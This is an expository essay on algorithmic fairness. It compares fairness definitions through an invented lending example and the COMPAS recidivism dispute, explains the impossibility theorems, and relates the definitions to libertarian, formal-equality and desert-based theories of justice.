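# Conflicting theories of justice and the choice of a fairness definition for algorithms

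## Scores, decisions and the main fairness definitions

The field of algorithmic fairness studies when it is fair to base decisions about people on statistical predictions. Lenders use such predictions to decide who gets credit, employers to decide whom to hire, and courts to decide who waits for trial in jail. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness for these prediction systems. A system that meets one definition usually fails another, so its builders have to choose among the definitions, and that choice is partly moral.

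Philosophers have long disagreed about justice. Some think it depends on how a society distributes money, jobs and other goods, but they differ over whether shares should be equal, follow merit, or do the most for the people who are worst off. Others think justice means following fair rules, whatever the outcome. Each view gives people who build algorithms some reason to prefer one definition of fairness over another, though the views often correspond only loosely to the definitions.

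Statistical work on fairness is older than machine learning. The textbook chapter *Classification* recounts how psychologists who studied educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s worked out criteria close to today's. Both they and later researchers started from a score that predicts how someone will do.

### From records to a score

A bank that wants to predict repayment starts with its past borrowers. It has a record of each borrower's income, employment and credit history, and knows whether they repaid the loan. Repayment is the target variable, also called the label. A learning algorithm searches the old records for patterns that go with repayment and produces a model. The model turns a new applicant's record into a score, which estimates how often people with such a record repay. If the score is accurate, about 80 of every 100 people who score 0.8 repay. The score doesn't show which 80,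 and *Classification* warns against reading it as any one person's probability of repaying.

The target variable in credit data may not show whether someone repaid. In data that the US Federal Reserve published in 2007, the recorded outcome was whether a person had fallen at least 90 days behind on an account or had acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account. Someone could do that and still repay in full. A bank also observes repayment only among people to whom it lent, so it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of definitions and their assumptions, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out that a model built only on past borrowers can therefore misjudge applicants unlike them.

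A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome. If 60 of every 100 applicants in a group would repay, its base rate is 60%. Base rates often differ between groups, and these differences cause much of the difficulty with fairness definitions.

### From a score to a decision

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to set a cut-off. The bank lends to everyone whose score is at or above some number *c* and refuses everyone below it.

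The choice of *c* depends on what the bank gains and loses on loans as well as on its predictions, so two banks could use the same model to score the same applicants and lend to different people. Suppose a bank gains *g* on a repaid loan and loses *l* on an unpaid one. Lending to someone with score *s* pays on average when *s* × *g* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *l*, that is, when *s* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). If gain and loss are equal, the cut-off is 0.5. If a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, a ratio that *Classification* uses for illustration, the cut-off rises to 6/7, or about 0.86.

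Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, conclude from this kind of case that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair. A prediction affects people only through the decisions based on it, and the modeller and the decision-maker are often different people or different companies. They mention a rival usage, in which "fairness" describes the statistical properties of the model and "justice" describes how the decision-maker allocates goods. The example of the two banks supports their conclusion for most of the measures below, since an approval rate cannot be calculated without the cut-off. Calibration is an exception because it is a property of the scores themselves and does not depend on any lending decision.

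If the scores are good estimates, using a single cut-off for everybody earns the bank the most money in each group as well as overall. Mitchell and colleagues list it as a fairness definition for that reason, but they also set out the assumptions behind the argument. One is that all mistakes of the same kind are equally harmful, though refusing someone a loan for education may do far more harm than refusing someone else a similar sum for a holiday home. Another is that the bank can only lend or refuse, when it could also offer a longer loan at lower interest.

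### Distributive and procedural justice

A bank that lends to some people and not to others is distributing something they want. This raises two questions about justice, and the distinction between them is not the same as the distinction between prediction and decision.

Distributive justice concerns who should get which benefits and burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* notes that theories differ over who the recipients are (individuals or groups, for instance) and over the basis for sharing, which might be equality, the greatest total, people's individual characteristics or free transactions. Procedural justice concerns how a decision must be made to be fair, whatever its result. A loan applicant who complains that people from her part of town get too few loans is raising a question of distributive justice. If she complains that the bank judged her on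 information unrelated to repayment, she is raising a question of procedural justice, and she could make that complaint even if the bank had lent to her.

Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast with a music school, where one can examine either how the admissions committee decides or who gets a place. They separate both from corrective justice, which repairs a wrong that one party has done to another, as when the school admits a student it had wrongly turned away. By their account, research on algorithms has mostly been about distribution. The questions of procedure and distribution can also overlap, since on the view that goods should follow free transactions, a distribution is just because of how it came about.

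### A bank with 1,200 applicants

An invented example makes the definitions easier to compare. A bank has 600 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 360 would repay a loan, and in group B, 240 would, so the base rates of repayment are 60% and 40%. The bank's model gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 (high) or 0.2 (low). In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would repay. Group A has 400 high scorers and group B has 200. The bank lends only to high scorers.

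| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 600 |
| Would repay | 360 | 240 |
| High scorers, who get loans | 400 | 200 |
| High scorers who repay | 320 | 160 |
| High scorers who do not repay | 80 | 40 |
| Low scorers, who get no loan | 200 | 400 |
| Low scorers who would have repaid | 40 | 80 |
| Low scorers who would not have repaid | 160 | 320 |

No real bank has the facts in the last two rows. By the formula above, the policy also makes business sense only if a bad loan costs between a quarter of and four times what a good one earns. Below that range, lending to low scorers would be profitable too, and above it, as at the six-to-one ratio, the bank would lend to nobody.

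The numbers are artificial, but the same pattern appears in the Federal Reserve's data on about 174,000 people. The distribution of credit scores differed strongly between racial groups, while people with the same score performed at roughly similar rates whatever their group.

### The group measures

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, S is the score, Y is the outcome (1 for someone who would repay, 0 for someone who would not) and D is the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal). The expression P(D = 1 | G = A) means the share of group A that gets a loan.

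Statistical parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The bank lends to 400 of the 600 applicants in A (66.7%) and 200 of the 600 in B (33.3%), so it fails statistical parity by a wide margin. The formula does not include the outcome Y, which appeals to people who distrust the recorded outcomes but also gives rise to the usual objections. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, observe that a lender could satisfy statistical parity by picking borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also observe that statistical parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ, so a bank that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 60% of A and 40% of B and still fail.

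Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same actual outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Among applicants who would repay, the bank lends to 320 of 360 in A, a true positive rate of 88.9%, and refuses the other 40, a false negative rate of 11.1%. In B it lends to 160 of 240, or 66.7%, and refuses 80, or 33.3%. A creditworthy applicant from B is therefore three times as likely to be refused as one from A. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly marks as positive, which here means applicants who would not repay but receive a loan. It is 80 of 240 in A, or 33.3%, and 40 of 360 in B, or 11.1%. The first gap favours applicants from A. The second does too if receiving a loan one cannot repay is a benefit, but it may not be, because a default damages the borrower's credit record.

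The word "positive" causes much confusion. In this example it refers to repayment, so a false positive is a loan that is not repaid. In studies of criminal justice it usually refers to reoffending, so a false positive is a person whom the system wrongly labels dangerous.

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, which covers only the people who would succeed:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

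This condition requires equal true positive rates. The bank fails it too, with a rate of 88.9% for one group and 66.7% for the other. Hardt and colleagues named the condition "equal opportunity", but political philosophers use that phrase for a much broader ideal.

Predictive parity turns the comparison around. It starts from people who received the same decision and looks at how they turned out:

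P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B), for d = 1 and for d = 0

The bank satisfies predictive parity. Among borrowers, 320 of 400 in A and 160 of 200 in B repay, which is 80% in each group. Among the people it refused, 20% in each group would have repaid. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending, applies predictive parity only to people above the cut-off. The bank also satisfies this narrower version.

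Calibration within groups is the same idea applied to scores:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

The bank's scores meet this condition because, in each group, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 and 20% of those with a score of 0.2 repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason for wanting calibration. If high scorers in one group repaid less often than high scorers in the other, a lender would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces approximate calibration without special effort, provided the model can infer group membership from the data, so a promise of calibration may commit a builder to little more than normal practice.

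Calibration guarantees predictive parity when there are only two scores, but not when there are more, as Chouldechova notes. A different bank might lend to everyone who scores above 0.5. If its borrowers in A all scored 0.9 and its borrowers in B all scored 0.6, the scores could be perfectly calibrated, but 90% of borrowers in A would repay and only 60% in B.

The bank looks even-handed on predictive parity but lopsided on equalized odds because the two measures divide the same number of wrongly refused people by different totals. The bank wrongly refuses 80 people in B and 40 in A. That is 20% of everyone it refused in each group (400 in B and 200 in A). But it is 33.3% of the 240 people in B who would have repaid, and 11.1% of the 360 in A. Mitchell and colleagues connect the two denominators with two points of view. The lender knows only scores and decisions when it acts, so it naturally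 groups people that way. An applicant who would have repaid is more likely to compare herself with others who would have repaid.

Other measures don't settle the matter either. The bank's decisions are correct for 480 of 600 applicants in each group, so it passes a test of equal accuracy. But it makes one wrongful refusal for every two bad loans in A, and two wrongful refusals for every bad loan in B, so it fails a test that requires the ratio between the two kinds of error to be the same in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version of equalized odds that compares average scores instead of decisions. Among people who would repay, the average score is 0.73 in A and 0.60 in B. Among people who would not, it is 0.40 in A and 0.27 in B.

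All the group measures can be computed from the table, but the table doesn't show how the numbers came about. Group B's lower scores could reflect lower incomes that result from earlier discrimination, a flaw in the bank's record-keeping, or something else, and the percentages would be the same in each case.

### Individual fairness

A person may not care much how her group fares on average. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) instead define fairness by comparing pairs of individuals. People who are similar in the respects that matter for the task should receive similar decisions. They show that a system can satisfy statistical parity and still be plainly unfair to particular people.

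Their formal version needs two distances. The first, d(i, j), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different applicants i and j are for the purpose at hand. The second measures how differently the system treats them. Dwork and colleagues allow decisions to involve chance, so M(i) stands for applicant i's chances of each possible decision. The condition, for every pair of applicants, is:

distance between M(i) and M(j) ≤ d(i, j)

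When the only options are a loan and a refusal, the distance on the left can be the difference between the two applicants' chances of a loan. The bank gives every high scorer a chance of 1 and every low scorer a chance of 0, so the distance is 1 for any pair of one high scorer and one low scorer. Whether this is acceptable depends on d. If high and low scorers count as completely unlike, d is 1 and the bank passes. If d is the difference between their scores, it is 0.6 and the bank fails. The bank could pass by holding a lottery that gave high scorers an 80% chance of a loan and low scorers a 20% chance, but a larger share of its loans would then go bad.

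So the definition is only as good as the measure of similarity, and people disagree about how anyone could establish that measure. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also allow for deliberate adjustments, such as the extra points that some college admissions offices add to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. If the measure can include such adjustments, choosing it involves a decision about justice.

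### Which gap matters

The bank's figures are equal by some measures and unequal by others. The bank could close individual gaps by moving its cut-offs, but it provably cannot satisfy all the group measures at once, because the groups' base rates differ (60% and 40%) and its predictions are imperfect.

The principle that like cases should be treated alike can support either predictive parity or equalized odds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out. It favours predictive parity if "alike" means having the same score, and equalized odds if it means having the same actual outcome. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, argue that every such measure rests on moral assumptions about the people it covers, in particular about what they can be held accountable for, which would mean that mathematics alone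 cannot settle the choice between measures.

The bank refuses loans to 33.3% of creditworthy applicants in group B, against 11.1% in group A. A creditworthy applicant from group B who is refused can point to this gap. The bank can answer that its borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups and that it applied one cut-off to everyone. Both descriptions of the 1,200 people are correct, so the question is which of the gaps between the two groups, if any, is an injustice.

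## Why the definitions cannot all be met at once

In 2016 a public dispute broke out over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Like the bank, COMPAS passed one fairness test and failed another.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe makes the COMPAS software. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

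The dispute began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation whose reporters concluded that the software was biased against black defendants. They explained their method in a companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated medium and high scores alike as predictions that someone would reoffend. Their counts give these rates:

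| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants: had a new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| No new arrest: had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| New arrest: had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Medium or high score: had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |
| Low score: had a new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35.0%) | 461 of 1,600 (28.8%) |

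ProPublica stressed the false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score (a false positive), and white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than black ones to have a low score (a false negative).

According to Chouldechova, Northpointe replied by applying a different test, predictive parity, and showed that COMPAS passed it at the relevant cut-offs. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested for calibration instead, found that COMPAS was well calibrated, and argued that ProPublica had failed to show any racial bias in the tool itself.

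Both sides calculated correctly. As in the lending example, the two measures divide the same errors by different totals. Among black defendants, 805 had a medium or high score but no new arrest. They make up 45% of the 1,795 who had no new arrest and 37% of the 2,174 who had a medium or high score. For white defendants, the figures are 23% and 41%.

Critics also objected to ProPublica's data and choices. Some thought the cut-off was too low, but when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, black defendants became three times as likely as white defendants to wrongly receive a high score. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica had handled screening dates, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values, including the 63% and 59%, but hardly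 changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Chouldechova's identity

COMPAS could not have passed both tests. Chouldechova explains why with a formula that links the error rates to the base rate.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the p × N people who have the outcome, the system correctly identifies a share equal to 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate:

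true positives = p × N × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be right. If it is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives. In general:

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p) × N people who do not have the outcome. Substituting the two lines above into that fraction makes N cancel out:

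FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the lending example, group A has a base rate of 0.6, a PPV of 0.8 and a true positive rate (1 − FNR) of 320/360. Group B has a base rate of 0.4, the same PPV and a true positive rate of 160/240.

Group A: 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.889 = 0.333

Group B: 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.111

These match the false positive rates in the bank's table.

Suppose the bank gave both groups the same PPV and the same false negative rate. The last two factors would then be equal, but p/(1 − p) would still be 1.5 in A and 0.667 in B, so the false positive rate in A would have to be 2.25 times the rate in B. The two rates could be equal only if the bank made no bad loans, because the PPV would then be 1 and both false positive rates would be zero. For COMPAS, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates,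 the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

In lending, the group with the higher base rate gets more loans that go bad. In criminal justice, the system wrongly marks more people as dangerous in the group with the higher rate of rearrest. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a calculation using a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives at every shared cut-off.

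Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use an invented example to isolate the effect of the base rate. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail, and an algorithm wrongly classifies 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. For the men, the number who fail doubles to 1,000, and everything else, including the error rates, stays the same. Among people the algorithm expects to succeed, 40% of the women fail, compared with 57% of the men. The algorithm's predictions of success are less reliable for men only because a larger share of men fail.

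### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before any cut-off turns them into decisions. Their theorem concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match the actual rates in each group, as the bank's do.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

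A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. With perfect prediction, everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With equal base rates, a lender could meet all three conditions by giving every applicant a score equal to the base rate, but that score would be useless for choosing borrowers. An informative score may still fail to meet all three, even when the base rates are equal.

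The proof works by adding up scores. If scores are calibrated, their total in each group must equal the number of people in that group who have the outcome. In group A, 400 scores of 0.8 and 200 scores of 0.2 add up to 360, which is the number who would repay. In group B the total is 240. Now suppose that both balance conditions also hold, so that people who would repay have the same average score *y* in both groups and people who would not have the same average score *x*. Then:

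Group A: 360*y* + 240*x* = 360

Group B: 240*y* + 360*x* = 240

The equation for group A is *x* = 1.5 × (1 − *y*), and the equation for group B is *x* = 0.667 × (1 − *y*). Both hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and many values of *x* and *y* would satisfy them.

The argument applies wherever the scores come from, even if a loan officer rates applicants by hand. Statistical parity is also incompatible with calibration, because calibration fixes the average score at 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

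### Three ways to make 600 loans

Suppose the bank has money for exactly 600 loans. Within each group, it lends to the highest scorers first and holds a lottery when it can lend to only some of the people with the same score. It could keep its single cut-off, or it could divide the loans to equalize either true positive rates or approval rates across groups. The figures for equal true positive rates are rounded averages over the lottery.

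| | One cut-off | Equal true positive rates | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to A / B | 400 / 200 | 327 / 273 | 300 / 300 |
| Loans repaid | 480 | 436 | 420 |
| Loans not repaid | 120 | 164 | 180 |
| Creditworthy people without a loan, A / B | 40 / 80 | 98 / 65 | 120 / 60 |
| True positive rate, A / B | 88.9% / 66.7% | 72.7% / 72.7% | 66.7% / 75.0% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 33.3% / 11.1% | 27.3% / 27.3% | 25.0% / 33.3% |
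| Share of borrowers who repay, A / B | 80% / 80% | 80% / 64% | 80% / 60% |

The single cut-off is best for the bank and for high scorers in A, all of whom get loans. The low scorers who would have repaid have the most reason to object, and B has twice as many of them as A.

Equalizing true positive rates moves about 73 loans from high scorers in A to low scorers in B. About 58 of the people in A who lose a loan would have repaid it. Of the 73 people in B who gain one, about 15 repay and 58 default. More creditworthy applicants in B get loans than before, but the total number of creditworthy people without a loan rises from 120 to 164. The false positive rates also become equal, so the bank fully satisfies equalized odds. This happens because the base rates of 60% and 40% are equally far from 50%. With other numbers, the bank would need a further adjustment to equalize the false positive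 rates.

Statistical parity moves 100 loans from A to B. Of the people in A who lose their loans, 80 would have repaid, while 20 of the 100 new borrowers in B repay and the other 80 default. Creditworthy applicants now have a 75% chance of a loan in B and a 66.7% chance in A, which reverses the original gap.

High scorers in B get a loan whichever rule the bank uses, and low scorers in A never do. A low scorer in A could fairly point out that 18% of people in B with the same score get loans when the bank equalizes true positive rates, and 25% do when it equalizes approval rates (statistical parity). The bank has to consider each applicant's group to follow either rule, and it also earns less. If a good loan gains one unit and a bad loan loses one, its profit falls from 360 units to 273 with equal true positive rates and to 240 with statistical parity.

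Because the bank can make only 600 loans, A loses when B gains. A bank that could lend more might raise the rate in B without lowering it in A, although four in five of the extra loans to low scorers would not be repaid.

### Approximate equality

Few people would insist that two error rates match exactly, so it matters how close the bank could get. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a more precise bound. For a calibrated score, a weighted average of the two gaps in class scores (one for people with the outcome, one for people without it) must be at least the difference in base rates times the score's average error. In the bank's case, the base rates differ by 0.2 and the scores miss the true outcome by 0.32 on average, so the minimum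 is 0.2 × 0.32, or 0.064. Both of the bank's actual gaps are 0.133.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that researchers have overstated the impossibility. They first counted the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs that are arithmetically possible when each may differ slightly between groups. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. They found the most when both base rates were close to 50%.

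They then turned to five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and an American census survey. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with a trait such as sex, race or education. For each pairing, an optimization program searched for a set of people to select such that the three measures were similar across groups, meaning that the ratio of one group's figure to the other's lay between 0.8 and 1.2. The program found such a set for all but three pairings. One exception was Taiwanese loan default by education, where default rates ran from 10.5% to 25.4%. When the same borrowers were grouped by sex, with default rates of 24.2% for men and 20.9% for women, the program found suitable sets of every size.

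The program made its selections using each person's actual outcome, which no lender can know in advance. The experiment therefore shows that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes them.

Their margins can also allow large differences. Suppose the example bank made only 150 loans, all to high scorers, with 65 going to A and 85 to B. Borrowers in both groups would repay 80% of the time. The false positive rates would be 5.4% and 4.7%, and the false negative rates 85.6% and 71.7%. Every ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the bank would pass. Yet a creditworthy applicant would have a 14% chance of a loan in A and a 28% chance in B. Bell and colleagues find that the measures are easier to reconcile when few people are selected, perhaps partly because, as in this example, almost everyone is turned down.

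### Separate demands on scores and decisions

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar 2021) requires calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions. The lending example shows how both can hold. When the bank equalizes true positive rates, 80% of borrowers in A repay, and 36% of the people it turns away in A would have repaid. In B the figures are 64% and 20%. The bank could give each person the matching rate as a new score, which would be 0.80 or 0.36 in A and 0.64 or 0.20 in B. These scores would be calibrated within each group. Applying a single cut-off of 0.5 to them would produce exactly the loans in the middle column of the table, with false positive and false negative rates equal across the groups.

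Creating these scores means picking about 73 high scorers in A by lottery and giving them a score of 0.36, the same as people who are much less likely to repay. That score is accurate for the mixed pool as a whole, but it discards the original model's information about which members are more likely to repay. Predictive parity still fails, at 80% against 64%. If bad loans were so costly that the bank's cut-off rose above 0.64, the bank would refuse everyone in B, and no other rescoring of its present data would let it make loans with equal error rates.

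Reich and Vijaykumar tested their method on the COMPAS data, where it removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender with American survey data, predicting who would manage to pay rent, mortgage and utilities. Here they equalized only the true positive rates, which had been 79.5% for people with more education and 66.1% for people with less. Both became 72.7%, and the lender's losses rose by about 3%. With a common alternative, leaving sensitive information out of the model, true positive rates fell to 60.3% and 51.8%, and the lender's losses were also higher. So some unfairness and some inaccuracy may come from poor data, and a builder can reduce both before facing the trade-off.

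### Which measures can be combined

Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined which of seven common fairness measures for yes-or-no decisions can be met at the same time when base rates differ. They found that any two can be met together, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three can, and no set of four can.

The bank has already met two of the five. With a single cut-off, it equalizes repayment among borrowers and among people it refuses, as well as overall accuracy (80% in each group). With equal true positive rates, it also equalizes false positive rates and overall accuracy (72.7% in each group). Two more add little, because when some pairs of measures are equal across groups, the ratio between the two kinds of error is automatically equal too.

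The remaining set combines statistical parity with equal true positive and false positive rates. If base rates differ, a lender can meet all three conditions only by making the true positive rate equal the false positive rate. This is mathematically possible but of no practical use, because people who would repay are then no more likely to get a loan than people who would not. A lottery open to all 1,200 applicants would have the same result. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also attributes the conflict between these measures to unequal base rates.

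The argument so far covers outcomes with two values, such as repaying or not. When the outcome is a quantity, such as the amount repaid, the impossibility does not necessarily follow, because differences between groups at some levels of the outcome can cancel differences at others. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that it returns under two further conditions: the make-up of the population shifts steadily in one direction as the outcome rises, and average predictions vary no more than the outcomes do.

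### From impossibility to choice

The theorem is about arithmetic, and drawing any conclusion about justice from it requires a further premise about what people are owed. Without making a mathematical mistake, Northpointe could use Chouldechova's identity to argue that unequal error rates were unavoidable given predictive parity, and ProPublica could use it to argue that predictive parity must be abandoned because unequal error rates are unacceptable.

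The theorem would show that every decision rule wrongs somebody only if all the conflicting definitions were requirements of justice. Some philosophers think only calibration is, in which case no morally important requirement has to be sacrificed. Others think the theorem is framed too narrowly, because it takes the difference in base rates between groups as given.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no definition. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that practitioners must choose their trade-offs to suit the setting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. These are sensible starting points, but each depends on a view about which mistakes matter most.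 Equal false positive rates in detention protect people a court might hold needlessly, but someone more worried about the victims of released defendants could ask for equal false negative rates.

The bank could also move only 30 loans from A to B instead of 73, which would narrow the gap in true positive rates without closing it. If it moves all 73, about 15 more creditworthy people in B get loans and about 58 creditworthy people in A lose theirs. A person who thinks loans should go to the applicants most likely to repay will see no reason to do this. To justify it, someone would have to explain why creditworthy applicants in B have a claim to an equal chance that outweighs the losses in A.

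## Equal treatment, merit and liberty

The view that loans should go to the applicants most likely to repay can rest on what the bank owes each applicant, not only on the bank's interests. When the bank equalizes true positive rates, some low scorers in group B get loans and none in group A do. If a low scorer in A asks why she had no chance, the bank can honestly answer only that she belongs to the wrong group. With a single cut-off, everyone the bank refuses has a lower estimated chance of repaying than everyone it accepts, so it never has to give that answer.

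Defenders of a common standard can add that lending rules are a poor tool for reducing inequality. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, compares the problem to a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. The city could exempt poorer drivers from its congestion charge, but it would do better to charge everyone and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a government could address group B's lower incomes while the bank kept one standard for all. Hedden accepts that such measures may be politically impossible, and that adjusting the algorithm may then be the best option left.

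However, people defend applying the same standard to everyone for different reasons. Some appeal to the freedom of owners, some to open competition and some to what people deserve, and they would not all build the same algorithm.

### Ownership and free exchange

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known libertarian theory of justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to his entitlement theory, a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. People become entitled to something by fairly acquiring it when nobody owned it, or by receiving it in a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers repairing past injustice. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on its history. Nozick contrasted this with "patterned" principles, which require shares to match something such as need or merit.

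Nozick's main argument against patterns uses the example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose a society has achieved whatever pattern seems most just. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket, and in one season a million people pay to see him. He now has $250,000, far more than anyone else, and the pattern no longer holds. Nozick saw no injustice in this, because the spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. To keep the pattern, a government would have to forbid such exchanges or keep taking back the proceeds.

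The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that these exchanges also affect people who take no part in them, because great wealth gives its owner power over others. Another common reply is that Nozick assumes people fully owned their original shares. If they held those shares subject to tax, the government wrongs nobody by taxing what Chamberlain earns.

A loan is a voluntary transfer of the bank's money. Under Nozick's theory, no applicant has a right to one, and the bank may choose borrowers by any accurate predictor, including race, or even by an inaccurate one if its owners accept the loss. Statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration all require some rate to be equal across groups, so they are patterned principles, and the theory supports none of them as a requirement of justice. A bank whose scores overrate one group may lose money, but under this theory it does not act unjustly.

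This permission covers only private owners. A court that jails a defendant because of a COMPAS score is using force on someone who has not been convicted. The permission also depends on how people came to own what they have. If group B is poorer because other people seized its land or kept it out of well-paid trades, present holdings may not be just by Nozick's own principles. He suggested that a rough way to repair such wrongs might be to make whichever group ends up worst off as well off as possible, which could justify a good deal of redistribution.

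Freedom to contract also helps an applicant less when lenders all make the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a model that learns, from a few chance defaults, to predict that people named Jamila won't repay their loans. If every bank uses the same model, a creditworthy Jamila cannot borrow from any of them, though no single bank has broken Nozick's rules.

### Open competition

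Formal equality of opportunity, often summed up as "careers open to talents", places limits on owners that Nozick would reject. It requires that positions be open to all and awarded on relevant qualifications, however the applicants acquired them. In lending, the relevant qualification is presumably the ability to repay, so the bank should judge applicants on that and disregard their race, sex or religion. The obvious way to build this into an algorithm is to remove those traits from its data.

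A bank meets the ideal of equal treatment as long as it treats a given income the same way in both groups. The results may still be unequal, for example because applicants in group B went to worse schools and earn less.

However, race may itself help predict repayment, so a defender of formal equality has to explain why a useful predictor is not a qualification. One answer is that a qualification helps a person do what is required. A steady income helps someone repay a loan, whereas race predicts repayment only because it is associated with other things. Taken strictly, this answer also excludes many other predictors, such as the make of an applicant's phone.

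### Desert

On most accounts, people deserve something because of what they have done or the qualities they have shown. What a person deserves usually doesn't depend on how others are treated. An employee who has earned a promotion can complain if she doesn't get it, even if her employer treats all her colleagues equally badly. So a model could satisfy every group fairness measure and still give many people less than they deserve.

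A person's score can differ from what they deserve, because a score is a forecast and desert depends mostly on the past. A cleaner who has paid every bill for ten years on a low wage may have earned a lender's trust, yet score below someone who has just inherited a fortune. The gap is wider in criminal justice. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reports that COMPAS probably uses age and sex as well as criminal history. Nobody deserves jail for being young and male, even though these traits may predict rearrest.

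One argument for equalized odds appeals to desert, since the measure compares people who behave in the same way. The argument is stronger when the outcome is a present fact about merit, such as the quality of an essay, than when it is future behaviour, such as repaying a loan. When the bank decides, nobody has yet repaid or defaulted, and it is hard to see how an applicant could already deserve a loan for something she will do later.

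The three views give different answers about what a lender may consider:

| Information about the applicant | Nozick | Formal equality | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, where it predicts repayment | Lender may use it | Lender must ignore it | Nobody earns it, so it should not count |
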